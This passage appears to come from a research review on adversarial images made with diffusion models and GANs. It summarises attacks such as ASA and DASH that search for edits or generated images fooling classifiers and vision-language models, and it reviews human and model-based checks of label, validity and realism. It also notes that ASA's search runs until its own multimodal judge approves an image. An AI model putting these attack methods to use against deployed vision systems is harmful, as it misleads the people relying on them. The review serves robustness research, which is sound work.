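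In the second stage, APA changes the starting noise, within a fixed distance of the original, to raise a classifier's loss. It also adds the classifier's gradient during the last denoising steps. To avoid fitting the attack to one classifier, it averages the gradient over mixtures of the final image and earlier estimates of it, after random resizing, padding and brightness changes.

APA therefore relies on similarity to the original, backed by a limit on distance, to preserve the image's meaning. The first-stage reward does not come from a classifier, so there is no reason to expect it to share a classifier's errors about what defines a class. But it doesn't distinguish the details that define a class from those that don't, so changing a bird's beak may lower the reward no more than changing a leaf of the same size. The second-stage reward doesn't protect meaning, because it rises whenever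 the classifier stops predicting y, whether the classifier is wrong or the object really has changed.

### A multimodal model as the judge

Song, Go and Jung (2026), in *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models*, replace the search through noise with a search through written instructions. Their attack, ASA, needs only the classifier's confidence scores. Gemma 4, a model that accepts both text and images, looks at a photograph and proposes three edits: a new background, different weather, and a different material or colour. FLUX.2, an image editor that follows written instructions, carries them out. Each edited image then gets the score

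J = (highest confidence in any wrong class) − (confidence in the right class),

which is above zero when the classifier is wrong. Gemma 4 sees which edit scored best and proposes more specific versions of it, while a second routine joins edits together and keeps a combination only if it raises J. The search stops after at most 100 queries to the classifier.

ASA succeeded on 94.1% of photographs against a ResNet-50 and 89.3% against Swin, a more modern network, with successful attacks averaging 9 and 13 queries respectively. None of four earlier query-based attacks exceeded 24% against Swin. Song, Go and Jung also partly addressed the burger and banana problem. They counted an attack as a failure if the instruction named another ImageNet class and the classifier predicted that class. This rule doesn't cover objects the editor adds that the instruction didn't mention.

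Before ASA accepts an image, Gemma 4, which also proposed the edit, compares it with the original and checks whether the main subject is still the same and the edit is plausible. If Gemma 4 rejects the image, its reason goes into the next round of proposals. The search can continue until it finds an image that the classifier gets wrong and Gemma 4 approves, so types of change that Gemma 4 tends to miss are likely to get through. Changes of colour need particular care, because an indigo bunting recoloured brown may no longer be recognisable as one.

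If the checking network, Gemma 4, makes the same mistake as the classifier, it rejects an image that the classifier really did get wrong. The attack then misses the errors that many networks share, which may be the most important ones. If Gemma 4 fails to detect that the subject has changed, it accepts an image with the wrong label, and the attack counts a false success. Agreement between two networks is therefore weaker evidence than a human label, even when one network is much larger.

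The group's other measures of naturalness are also automatic. One uses DINOv2, a network that describes images by their general features, to measure similarity to the original. ASA scored 0.78 to 0.80 and ACA only 0.51 to 0.53, which supports the complaint by Jiang and colleagues that ACA changes images too much. ACA's images also fooled more classifiers on average than ASA's, but some of that advantage may come from images that no longer show the original object.

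Song, Go and Jung also reused successful instructions on 21,500 other photographs from the same classes. With instructions found by attacking Swin, eleven classifiers got an average of 43.4% of the photographs wrong. With instructions written without the guided search, the average was 31.1%, so the search added about 12 points. Swin got 36.7% wrong, compared with 49.5% for the ResNet-50, so the instructions seem to work more by making photographs harder to classify in general than by exploiting a weakness peculiar to Swin. These error rates also appear to include photographs that a classifier would have got wrong without any edit.

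### Finding the same error in real photographs

All these attacks end with an image that a generator made or altered. *DASH* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) also uses the generated image to search for real ones. It targets vision-language models, which answer written questions about a picture. The question is always whether a certain object is visible, and an error is a "yes" when the object is absent.

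For each object, a language model first writes 50 descriptions of scenes that might mislead the target but do not contain the object. The attack then adjusts the text input C of a fast, one-step diffusion model to minimise

−log p(yes | image) − log(1 − d(image)),

where p is the target's probability of answering "yes" and d is the confidence of a separate object detector that the object is present. The second term keeps the attack from simply drawing the object.

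DASH then uses each of the 50 generated images to query a CLIP index, which returns the 20 most similar pictures from ReLAION-5B, a collection of billions of web images. It keeps those for which the target outputs "yes" and the detector detects nothing, even at a very low threshold. For every picture it keeps, it retrieves 50 similar ones, removes near-duplicates, and tests the rest too. An error that recurs across a group of similar pictures is unlikely to be an accident of one picture.

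With PaliGemma as the target and 380 objects, this produced 221,700 images in 3,895 groups, compared with 99,300 images from searching with the written descriptions alone. The generated images also led to errors that would have been hard to guess. PaliGemma reported a leopard in photographs of beads, perhaps because "leopard beads" exist, and another target reported a dam in pictures of orange leaves, bare feet and a park bench.

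These web pictures are stronger evidence than the generated images that led to them. The attack optimised each generated image against both the target and the detector, so the image might contain a hidden pixel pattern, or an object drawn so strangely that the detector missed it. Nobody adjusted the web pictures to fool either network. Most are photographs, so they also show that the error occurs on images people really take, which a synthetic image can only suggest.

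The labels still need checking, because DASH selects pictures in which the detector finds nothing, and the detector sometimes misses the object. Augustin and colleagues examined ten random pictures for each of the 380 objects. The object was present in 5.2%, and it was unclear whether it was present in another 7.8%, leaving 87% as confirmed errors. They also checked 137 apparent errors by PaliGemma on POPE, an established test with human-made labels, and found that 25.5% of the pictures contained the object and 22.6% were unclear.

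The web pictures transferred less well to some other models. Those found by using generated images against PaliGemma fooled one version of LLaVA-NeXT 43% of the time, but the largest Qwen2-VL only 15%. For a harder test, the group took pictures that fooled both Qwen2-VL and Llama 3.2-VL, and two people confirmed the labels of 1,341 of them. GPT-4o-mini, which was not used to select the pictures, wrongly answered "yes" for 23.3%.

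The method finds errors but does not measure how common they are, since it discards every picture that the target gets right. It also relies on CLIP to judge which pictures are similar, and LLaVA-NeXT uses CLIP to process images, so the method's groups of errors may partly reflect what CLIP confuses. A failed search is only weak evidence that the target handles a scene correctly, because ReLAION-5B may contain too few pictures of an unusual scene.

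A similar search could test NatADiff's central claim more directly than FID does. In one of NatADiff's examples, the attack pushes an image of a tiger towards the class "toilet paper". If real photographs of tigers with the same features also fooled the classifier, and people confirmed that the photographs showed only tigers, the error would not depend on anything Stable Diffusion generated.

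## Human checks of generated images: label, validity and visible alteration

The people who checked DASH's web pictures only had to say whether a certain object was present. An image that a generator has made or altered raises three questions:

- **Validity:** does it belong to any of the classifier's classes?
- **Label:** does it show the intended class?
- **Visible alteration:** can people tell that a program made or changed it?

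People can check whether a generated image has the intended label, whether it is valid, and whether it looks altered. A generator meant to draw a 5 may produce a perfect 6, which is valid and looks genuine but has the wrong label. A photograph of a lizard with odd red patches looks altered, yet everyone still sees a lizard. Song and colleagues judge whether a misclassified image is an unrestricted adversarial example by its validity and true label, while Fazlija and colleagues also limit how altered it may look. Attack papers often combine these checks. In the AC-GAN experiments, for example, raters could answer "N/A", but the published success rate doesn't separate unrecognisable images from clear drawings of another digit.

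### What counts as a valid input

Software engineers use test input generators to make images that expose a classifier's mistakes. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) compared five of these programs with the help of 220 Mechanical Turk workers. It defines a valid input as one "to which a human can confidently assign a label taken from the input domain", which is almost the same as the definition of a legitimate image. A crudely edited picture of a dog can be valid without looking realistic, and a valid image can have the wrong label.

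Two of the programs, DeepXplore and DLFuzz, change pixels. DeepJanus redraws a digit as a vector graphic and moves its control points. Sinvad and Feature Perturbations use generative models. Each program produced 100 misclassified images from the digit 5 in MNIST and another 100 in SVHN. All except DeepJanus also produced 20 misclassified images of pizza for an ImageNet classifier. Two people judged each image. If the two disagreed about whether it was valid, Riccio and Tonella discarded it.

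### Reconstruction error as an automatic check

A VAE can serve as a rough automatic check of validity. Because it has practised rebuilding only the classifier's training images, it should rebuild similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. The tester measures the reconstruction error E(x), the difference between an image x and its rebuilt version, and accepts x if

E(x) ≤ τ.

Riccio and Tonella tried two validators that choose the threshold τ in different ways. SelfOracle fits a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive numbers, to the errors on the training images and sets τ so that 0.01% of the distribution lies above it. DAIV needs a second set of images that are certainly invalid, such as clothing for a digit classifier, and picks the threshold that best separates the two sets. DAIV's score also accounts for the VAE's uncertainty about each pixel.

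Averaged over the datasets, the validators accepted 84% of the images, and their verdicts matched the human raters' in 78% of cases. Riccio and Tonella call this a good match, but a rule that accepted every image would have matched the raters in about 88% of cases, averaged the same way, because the raters considered most of the images valid.

The validators rejected many good images because of harmless differences from the training data. DLFuzz's faint grey noise on the black background of MNIST digits made DAIV reject 59 of 99 digits that people accepted. On ImageNet, both validators instead accepted all 80 images, including some from Sinvad that people saw as meaningless patchwork, because the VAEs had learned so many edges and textures that they could rebuild nearly anything.

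People agreed that 26 images from two methods that use generative models, Sinvad and Feature Perturbations, were invalid, but both validators accepted all 26. This is expected because the generators and validators learned from the same kind of data, so the generators seldom produce textures that a validator can't reconstruct. Reconstruction error can't reveal a wrong label either, since a VAE trained on all ten digits can reconstruct a 6 as easily as a 5.

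### Valid images with the wrong label

Sinvad adds a random number to one entry of the latent code and uses the classifier's output to guide the search. Its generator was a VAE for both digit datasets and BigGAN for ImageNet. Feature Perturbations, by Dunn and colleagues, changes the values inside a GAN's layers. The table gives the results of the human checks for both methods. The last column is calculated from the published percentages and also counts an image as a failure if the raters disagreed on it.

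| Program and data | Valid, % | Label kept, % of valid images | Valid with label kept, of all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinvad, MNIST | 100 | 58 | about 56 of 100 |
| Sinvad, SVHN | 90 | 9 | about 6 of 100 |
| Sinvad, ImageNet | 60 | 83 | 5 of 20 |
| Feature Perturbations, MNIST | 99 | 54 | about 50 of 100 |
| Feature Perturbations, SVHN | 81 | 46 | about 28 of 100 |
| Feature Perturbations, ImageNet | 100 | 100 | 20 of 20 |

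On SVHN, people accepted 90% of Sinvad's images as house numbers but saw a 5 in only 9% of those, so a validity score alone would have missed an almost complete failure to preserve the label. Riccio and Tonella suspect that Sinvad strays too far because, unlike Feature Perturbations, it doesn't keep the generator's internal values within the range seen in training. Classifier quality probably matters too, since the share of false finds rises as classifiers improve.

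The human labels for SVHN images are doubtful even when no generator is used. DLFuzz adds only slight noise, which should hardly ever turn a 5 into another digit, yet only 50% of its valid SVHN images kept their label. SVHN pictures are small and blurry and sometimes include part of a neighbouring number, so some raters may have misread them or named the wrong digit. Riccio and Tonella report no human labels for unaltered photographs, which would have shown how often this happens. But Sinvad's 9% is far below DLFuzz's 50%, so rater error can't explain all of Sinvad's label changes.

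The perfect score for Feature Perturbations on ImageNet is based on only 20 images of pizza, so the true rate could be as low as about 83%. The score is also weak evidence about classes that are easier to confuse than pizza.

### The same search with three kinds of generator

In *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, Maryam, Biagiola, Riccio and colleagues (2024) extended this work to diffusion models. They ran the same search with VAEs, GANs and Stable Diffusion 1.5, so that differences in the results would come mainly from the generators.

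The search starts from a generated image that the classifier classifies correctly and makes 25 slightly different latent codes. It scores each resulting image with ASA's formula with the sign reversed, so the score falls below zero when the classifier is wrong. It keeps the ten codes with the lowest scores, replaces the others with randomly altered mixtures of those ten, and repeats for up to 250 rounds. If the best score stops improving, it doubles the size of the random changes. The search needs the classifier's confidence scores but not its gradients.

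Two people judged each image, with 364 raters in all. Each cell below gives the number of misclassified images, how many of those both raters considered valid, and how many of the valid images kept their label. All counts are for the larger of two initial step sizes.

| Task | VAE | GAN | Stable Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99, 73, 36 | 96, 67, 42 | 87, 35, 12 |
| SVHN | 66, 26, 8 | 83, 30, 15 | 95, 22, 4 |
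| CIFAR-10 | 39, 12, 4 | 69, 22, 5 | 87, 54, 37 |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | 14, 14, 9 | 85, 71, 23 | 87, 82, 46 |
| ImageNet, pizza | 25, 20, 15 | 99, 86, 44 | 73, 73, 63 |

Stable Diffusion was the worst choice for digits and usually the best for photographs. The group suggests that it struggled with MNIST because it was originally trained on colour images. On CIFAR-10 it produced 37 usable images, about seven times the GAN's 5. (The text gives "32×", which seems to be the difference between the two counts.) For ImageNet, the group fine-tuned a separate copy of Stable Diffusion on each of the two classes, which probably made it easier to keep the label.

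Even so, almost half of the valid teddy bear images lost their label. The prompt may have had too little influence during the search. The group used a guidance scale of 3.5 to make the starting images but only 1.4 for the altered ones, and a lower scale ties the image less closely to the prompt. NatADiff used a scale of 7.5.

Starting with a larger step did not clearly reduce validity or label preservation. Maryam and colleagues attribute this to the class labels and prompts, and to the search keeping latent codes within the range seen in training. But the search enlarges small steps whenever it gets stuck, so the difference between the two settings may have shrunk during the search.

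Only 43% of Stable Diffusion's misclassified images kept their label here, which looks worse than the 70% that Kollovieh and colleagues found for guided diffusion images in the style of CIFAR-10. Part of the difference may come from the voting rule. If each rater independently has an 80% chance of seeing the intended class in every image, two raters will both see it in 64% of images, while a majority of five will see it in 94%. Discarding the images on which two raters disagree also gives 94%, if two wrong raters always choose the same class.

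### Testing whether an alteration is visible

None of these raters had to say whether an image looked altered. SCOOTER, the framework of Fazlija and colleagues, concentrates on that question. Let P_H(y | x) be the share of people who would give image x the label y, and let R_H(x) be a person's rating of how real it looks. The attack starts with a photograph x that the classifier f gets right and turns it into x′. The result counts as an unrestricted adversarial example if

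1. the label with the highest P_H is the same for x and x′;
2. f(x′) differs from that label;
3. | E[R_H(x′)] − E[R_H(x)] | ≤ Δ.

The third condition compares the average ratings of altered images with those of other images from the same source, so they only have to look as natural as ordinary ImageNet photographs, which are often old and badly lit.

Ratings run from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"), and the tolerance Δ is 0.2, a twentieth of that range. The researchers chose it by repeatedly drawing smaller sets of participants from their first three experiments and checking how much the average rating of real photographs varied. The tolerance therefore reflects differences between groups of raters, not a measured limit below which people stop noticing changes.

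Fazlija and colleagues used an equivalence test because an ordinary significance test can easily miss a real difference between two averages when the study is small. The equivalence test starts by assuming that the averages differ by more than 0.2, and an attack passes only if the data rule out such a difference in both directions.

Participants first had to read five colour-vision plates without a mistake, then pass a comprehension test by identifying the edited image in at least five of six pairs. In the main task, each person rated 50 real photographs and 50 altered ones, and completed six attention checks. Three of the checks were heavily corrupted images, and three contained written instructions about which answer to choose. Anyone who failed two or more was excluded. Of the 128 people invited to the first experiment, 17 failed the colour test, 16 failed the comprehension test, 5 failed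 the attention checks and 16 left for other reasons, so 74 remained.

This screening removes careless answers, but it also makes the participants unusually alert. They had just read about common alterations, practised finding them, and knew to look for them. Someone glancing at a picture for another reason would probably notice less.

### Six attacks that people could see

The study had 346 participants and covered six attacks, all against a ResNet-50 trained to resist changes of up to 4/255. Three attacks change colours. SemAdv shifts the hue and saturation of the whole image, cAdv recolours it with a colourisation network, and NCF recolours each region using colours common in real scenes. The other three use diffusion models. DiffAttack changes the latent image while trying to preserve its layout, AdvPP samples images that are likely to fool the classifier and close in meaning to the original,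 and ACA is the photo-editing attack that Jiang and colleagues criticised over how similar its images are to the originals.

| Attack | Fooled the classifier, % | Altered images, mean rating | Real photographs, mean rating | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | 14.2 | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | 30.8 | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| NCF | 92.2 | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2 | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
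| AdvPP | 8.1 | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | 42.8 | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |

None of the six passed the equivalence test. Failing it does not by itself prove that people can see the changes, but even the smallest gap, for AdvPP, was more than five times the tolerance. AdvPP also made people less sure about the real photographs, whose average rating fell to 0.59.

Attacks that used diffusion were not always harder to notice. SemAdv, the simplest attack, had a smaller gap than DiffAttack and nearly matched ACA. Fazlija and colleagues note that the colour changes were more obvious in their study than in the sample images published with NCF and cAdv. The robust classifier may have forced the attacks to make larger changes, so the same attacks might be harder to notice against an ordinary classifier.

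Automatic measures of image quality gave a very different ranking. NCF had the best Fréchet distance, a relative of FID, at 147, while AdvPP had the worst at 1,865. The group takes this as evidence that such measures don't match human judgement. However, each score covers only the images that fooled the classifier, about 2,700 for NCF and 240 for AdvPP. Small sets tend to get worse scores, so the number of images may explain much of the ranking. Measures that compare each altered image with its original avoid this problem and provide stronger evidence. Even the best of 15 such measures rarely had a correlation above 0.3 with people's ratings.

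### Does a visible alteration matter?

Participants in SCOOTER did not have to say what an image showed, so the ratings test only the third condition of the definition. The label is particularly uncertain for ACA, whose results Fazlija and colleagues describe as new images that only vaguely resemble the originals. A low rating could mean that the colours are strange but the label is intact, or that the object has become hard to recognise.

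If an alteration leaves the correct label unchanged, misclassifying the image is a mistake whether or not people notice the alteration. A lizard with red patches is still a lizard, and a system that has to recognise lizards should cope with unusual colours. Brown and colleagues set the same standard for their planned contest, in which raters would have judged only whether the picture clearly showed a bird or a bicycle.

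Visible alteration matters when a person might step in. A moderator who sees an oddly coloured photograph may look more closely or remove it, so an attacker who needs to get past both the moderator and the classifier has to avoid noticeable changes. If nobody looks at the image before the classifier acts, such changes don't hinder the attack. A paper that claims its images would go unnoticed should test that claim separately from checking the images' labels.

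The definition leaves out images made from scratch because they have no original, but it could be extended to cover them. Researchers could replace the first two conditions with the requirements that people see the intended class y and that f returns a different class. The third condition compares averages, and SCOOTER's participants did not see matched pairs in the main task, so generated images could be compared with unrelated real photographs in the same way. The realism test for the StyleGAN attack by Poursaeed and colleagues was close to this, but it asked for a yes-or-no answer and had no equivalence test.

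### Language models as judges

A SCOOTER study costs about £215 per attack, so Fazlija and colleagues also gave the images to GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that accepts pictures. GPT-4o rated the images one at a time on the same scale, for under five dollars per attack.

GPT-4o gave positive ratings to 95.8% of real photographs. For four of the attacks (SemAdv, cAdv, NCF and DiffAttack), it gave negative ratings to 89% to 95% of the altered images. It flagged only 61% of ACA's images and 29% of AdvPP's. AdvPP was also the attack people found hardest to see, so GPT-4o missed the most where a substitute for people would be most useful. A low score from GPT-4o is a reason to reject an attack without asking human raters, but a high score doesn't show that people would be fooled.

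Two papers from 2026 report closer agreement between automatic checks and people on other questions about generated images. In *Agentic Image Generation in the Wild*, a model and human annotators agreed on whether the image showed the right target for 98 of 100 images. In *GenOlympiad*, automatic pass-or-fail answers matched the majority of three people on 348 of 365 questions (95.3%). On 117 questions that needed supporting evidence, agreement was 68.4% when the model answered directly and 91.5% when the procedure added an evidence step.

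High agreement can be misleading if nearly every image is correct. If 98 of 100 images show the right thing, a judge that approves all of them agrees with people 98% of the time and catches no errors, much like the VAE validators. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance from how often each side gives each answer. The judge that approves everything gets κ = 0. In *Order Is Not Layout* (2026), which compares four judge models with human labels on 2,400 samples, κ ranged from 0.47 to 0.81. The choice of model therefore makes a large difference.

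A second judge may not catch many of the first judge's mistakes. Any two of the three judges in *GenOlympiad* agreed on more than 96% of the questions. If each judge independently made mistakes on about 4.7% of questions, two of them would agree on only about 91%. The judges therefore seem to share many of their mistakes.

None of the 2026 comparisons used adversarial images. An attack selects images that at least one neural network gets wrong, so a judge may do worse on them than on ordinary generated images. The risk is greater if the attack keeps searching until the judge accepts an image, as ASA does with Gemma 4. Researchers would need human labels for a sample of the images a judge accepted to know how far to trust it.

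### Do people disagree at a classifier's boundary?

Many attacks stop as soon as the classifier's answer changes, leaving the image near a boundary between two classes. If people are also unsure about such images, the label most of them choose is weak evidence that the classifier is wrong. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, tested whether people are unsure, using handwritten digits.

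They guided a diffusion model in two ways. One method makes a single classifier give equal probability to two digits, such as 3 and 7. The other makes one classifier confident in 3 and a second classifier confident in 7, by minimising

L = H(p₁, q₁) + H(p₂, q₂),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two classifiers' predictions, q₁ and q₂ are the desired predictions, and the cross-entropy H measures the mismatch between them.

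The group tested validity and label in separate experiments. In the first, participants saw a preliminary set of images and answered only "Is this image a digit?" The group trained a network on their answers and used it to steer the generation of a new set and filter the results. Other participants then had to choose a digit from 0 to 9 for each new image. This left 19,943 images with answers from 246 people. Without the first experiment, the group could have mistaken meaningless shapes for ambiguous digits, because the second gave participants no way to reject an image.

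People disagreed about roughly half of the images. For about 80% of the images, at least four fifths of the answers named one or both of the intended digits. More than 35% of the images for 1 and 7, and for 4 and 9, succeeded in dividing people between the two digits, but fewer than 3% did for 1 and 8. An image can therefore lie on a classifier's boundary between a 1 and an 8 without looking ambiguous to people.

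Wei and colleagues counted an image as divided if at least 10% of people chose each of two digits and the two digits together received at least 80% of the answers. With about six answers per image, one dissenting person was enough. Some of the dissent may have been carelessness, because participants needed to get only 70% of the attention checks right to stay in the study. A five-to-one split still gives a clear label under the majority rule that Song and colleagues used, but under a rule of unanimity the image would no longer count as legitimate.

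A classifier's uncertainty was a poor guide to human disagreement. For one network, the rank correlation between the two was 0.08 before the group trained the network on people's answers and 0.74 afterwards. The first value is low partly because the two methods used to choose the images deliberately made classifiers either evenly split or very confident. Still, an attacker can't assume that an image is clear to people just because the classifier is confident about it.

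The group also ran a smaller test on nine broad ImageNet classes and reports similar results. It was easier to make people disagree about natural images than about digits. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering Human Perceptual Variability* (2025) applies the idea to facial expressions, with 66 participants and 1,678 images, and argues that the boundaries between emotions differ from person to person.

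Some of the disagreement over digits also seems to reflect lasting differences between people. Wei and colleagues tested 18 participants in a laboratory, trained a separate classifier on each person's answers, and generated new digits for pairs of participants that were meant to make one person see, for instance, a 3 and the other a 7. The two people split between the intended digits only about 3 percentage points more often than on the earlier images, but when they did split, it was in the intended direction 12 points more often. For images like these, the majority label can depend on who the raters are.

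## Legitimate images that the generator cannot produce

Human raters can judge only the images a generator makes, so even if a search of its whole range finds no classifier errors, the classifier is still untested on legitimate images outside that range. To find out how much the generator leaves out, researchers have to start from real photographs.

### Training on generated images and testing on real ones

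One can estimate what is missing by training a new classifier only on generated images. If the generated images include every kind of balloon, the classifier should recognise balloons in photographs about as well as one trained on photographs. Others had tried this on smaller GANs before Ravuri and Vinyals (2019) made it a standard measure in *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models*. They replaced every ImageNet training image with a generated image of the same class, trained a ResNet-50 on these, and tested it on the real validation photographs, 50 for each class. The share of these photographs it classifies correctly is the **classification accuracy score**, or CAS.

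A ResNet-50 trained on real photographs classified 73.1% of test photographs correctly. When trained on images from BigGAN-deep, a leading GAN of the time, it classified 42.7% correctly. (The abstract swaps two figures. According to the results, accuracy fell by 41.6% in relative terms, and the share of photographs whose true class was among the five most probable answers fell by 27.9%.) Accuracy fell for nearly every class, but rose slightly for six, including red foxes and strawberries. For balloons, paddlewheels, pencil sharpeners and spatulas, the classifier trained on generated images got none of the 50 photographs in each class right.

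BigGAN-deep may be able to generate balloons despite its score of zero. Its balloons might be too alike, malformed or mislabelled, and CAS does not distinguish between these faults. A high CAS does not prove good coverage because, as Ravuri and Vinyals point out, a generator that had memorised the training set would score as well as the real data without producing any new images.

One of their experiments separates variety from quality. BigGAN users can exclude extreme latent codes by redrawing every entry outside ±2τ, and a small τ gives cleaner but more uniform images. The table also includes VQ-VAE-2, a kind of VAE, which both samples new images and copies the real training photographs by encoding and decoding them.

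| Training images | CAS, % | Inception score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN-deep, τ = 0.2 | 5.1 | 339 | 20.8 |
| BigGAN-deep, τ = 0.5 | 15.7 | 316 | 14.4 |
| BigGAN-deep, τ = 1.0 | 39.1 | 215 | 7.4 |
| BigGAN-deep, τ = 1.5 | 42.7 | 109 | 11.8 |
| BigGAN-deep, τ = 2.0 | 41.0 | 50 | 28.7 |
| VQ-VAE-2, new samples | 54.8 | 43 | 38.1 |
| VQ-VAE-2, copies of photographs | 69.9 | 204 | 8.7 |
| Real photographs | 73.1 | 332 | 2.5 |

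At τ = 0.2, the images have a better Inception score than real photographs, but a classifier trained on them labels only 5.1% of real photographs correctly. All five rows use the same generator, so the lack of variety must cause most of that failure.

The two VQ-VAE-2 rows show that the decoder can reproduce almost everything a classifier needs from the training photographs, but random samples rarely include some of it. An attacker who searches the codes might therefore find images that sampling misses.

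### Why FID can look good

FID measures the distance between the feature statistics of two sets of images, with all classes pooled. If a generator is perfect for 999 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, but the average features of its balloon images are off by a distance D, the overall mean moves by D/1,000, which adds only D²/1,000,000 to the FID. The covariances are also pooled, so a lack of variety among the balloon images hardly affects them.

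A class with zero accuracy lowers the overall CAS by at most about a tenth of a percentage point, so it is also easy to miss. But CAS can be computed for each class from its 50 validation photographs. Ravuri and Vinyals consider per-class FID unreliable because FID is biased with few images.

FID can also rank generators in the wrong order. BigGAN-deep at τ = 1.0 has a better FID than VQ-VAE-2's copies of the photographs, even though the copies look almost identical to the originals and give a CAS 31 points higher. Across the BigGAN-deep settings, Ravuri and Vinyals report a correlation of only 0.16 between FID and accuracy. Both improve as τ increases to 1.0, but beyond that FID gets much worse while accuracy barely changes.

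### Diffusion models and newer results

Diffusion models closed much of the gap on ImageNet. CDM, a diffusion model trained directly on ImageNet, has a CAS of 63.0%. In *Synthetic Data from Diffusion Models Improves ImageNet Classification*, Azizi, Kornblith and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Google's text-to-image model Imagen on ImageNet. They reached 65.0% with images 256 pixels wide and 69.2% with images 1,024 pixels wide, even though they shrank the larger images before training the classifier. Some of the gain probably comes from Imagen's earlier training on a much larger collection of images.

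The difference may be larger than the remaining four points. Adding 1.2 million of the larger generated images to the real training set raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.4% to 78.1%, but adding 10.8 million lowered it to 73.7%. Azizi and colleagues suspect a bias in the generator.

On CIFAR-10, a much easier dataset, the gap has nearly closed. In 2019, BigGAN scored 71.9%, compared with 92.6% for real photographs. *Improved Diffusion-based Generative Model with Better Adversarial Robustness* (2025) uses a different classifier and reports 91.0% for a diffusion model called ADM and 92.5% for real photographs.

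General text-to-image models do far worse. For each of 13 such models, *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) trained a ResNet-50 on the model's images, then tested it on real photographs and on new images from the same model. The table gives some of the results.

| Source of the training images | Accuracy on real photographs, % | Accuracy on the same model's images, % |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 73.0 | – |
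| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 45.5 | 79.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 | 39.4 | 92.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large | 28.2 | 77.6 |
| Flux-dev | 19.3 | 95.5 |
| Qwen | 9.9 | 97.9 |

The last classifier is nearly perfect on Qwen's images but gets nine out of ten real photographs wrong, so testing on one generator's images can greatly overestimate a classifier's accuracy on photographs. This is an extreme case, because attackers usually target classifiers trained on photographs, and the test images were ordinary samples rather than the results of a search.

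Newer models did not do better. Stable Diffusion 1.5, the model behind NatADiff, scored highest of the 13. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* suggests the generated classes are easier to tell apart than real ones. A lack of variety would have that effect, but it may not be the only cause of the low scores. Azizi and colleagues found that Imagen without fine-tuning, given only short class names, also produced poor training data. They blame names with several meanings, which lead to wrong labels, and possibly the strong guidance Imagen normally uses.

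In their experiments with the fine-tuned model, weaker guidance gave a higher CAS, and they chose a weight of 1.25 for the first stage and 1.0 (no guidance) for the next. NatADiff used 7.5 with its own model. Strong guidance may thus reduce label errors while widening the coverage gap, much as a small τ does in BigGAN.

A more direct test is whether a network can tell real and generated images apart. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) used four current generators to recreate eight ImageNet classes, with prompts based on descriptions of the real photographs. A network could easily separate the real images from the generated ones, and the paper concludes that the two sets may hardly overlap. The network may have relied on faint traces that people never notice, so the result doesn't mean that whole kinds of object are missing.

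The same work trains a classifier on correctly labelled generated images and deliberately mislabelled real ones, and treats the outcome as further evidence that the two sets are separate. A classifier that learned both sets of labels would be right on the generator's images and wrong on real photographs, and no search of the generator's range could reveal those errors. For ordinary classifiers, *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* finds that the error on generated images at least moves in the same direction as the error on real ones.

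### Objects that vanish from the scene

A low CAS shows that something is wrong, but not which objects are missing. To find out, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, used a network to assign every pixel in 10,000 real and 10,000 generated scenes to one of 336 kinds of object. They then compared the average area that each kind covered in the real and generated sets.

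People, cars and fences covered too little area in the church images generated by Progressive GAN. Its bedroom images lacked people, cushions, carpets, lamps and several types of furniture. StyleGAN's bedrooms matched real ones much better, but still had too few doors, wardrobes and people. Rarity does not fully explain these gaps, because people are more common than fountains in the church photographs, but Progressive GAN underrepresented people more.

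The group then tried to reproduce particular photographs. Finding a latent code for a given photograph is hard in a deep GAN, so a failed search might say more about the search than about the GAN. They therefore divided the generator g into early and late layers and searched for an input to the late layers, g_late, that would reproduce the photograph. Since

range(g) ⊂ range(g_late),

anything that the late layers cannot produce is also beyond the whole generator. On images that the GAN itself had made, the method recovered the original almost perfectly. That makes it a credible test, though not a proof, because a photograph unlike any GAN image is harder to search for.

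The GAN left these objects out entirely rather than blurring or distorting them. A large figure in front of a church disappeared, leaving a plausible church. Such omissions are hard to notice when checking the images by hand, because each image looks fine. If a classifier failed whenever people stood in front of a church, a search of this GAN's images could easily miss the fault.

Users of current text-to-image models can often get a missing object to appear by naming it in the prompt. But that only helps a tester who already suspects that the object matters. The accuracy scores from 2026 show that the default images still lack something, but not what it is.

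### What a proof over a generator's range covers

Incomplete coverage matters even more for proofs than for searches, because people tend to treat a proof as final. Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020), in *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, proved statements about every image along a path in latent space. Unlike certified defences against pixel changes, their method can cover large visible changes, such as a head turning from one side to the other.

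They start with a photograph of a face and its mirror image, and encode both to get codes e₁ and e₂. A decoder turns the codes on the straight line between them into faces at intermediate angles. A second network, the detector, looks for 40 attributes, such as "bald" or "young", in each face. The aim is to prove that its answer for an attribute is the same all the way along the line:

sign n_A(n_D(e)) = sign n_A(n_D(e₁)) for every e between e₁ and e₂,

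where n_D is the decoder and n_A the detector's score for that attribute.

The verifier, ApproxLine, follows the line through both networks. Linear layers keep the line straight, but a step that replaces negative numbers with zero can bend it, so ApproxLine splits the line wherever a number changes sign. The number of pieces can grow too large to handle, so it encloses some neighbouring short ones in boxes. The boxes contain extra points, so ApproxLine may fail to prove a true statement, but it never proves a false one. It proves the statement if the detector's score has the same sign on every remaining piece and box.

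Many earlier verifiers enclose the whole path between two images in a single convex region. This region must include the pixel-by-pixel average of the two images, a meaningless overlay of two faces, and the proof then fails because of images that the decoder never makes.

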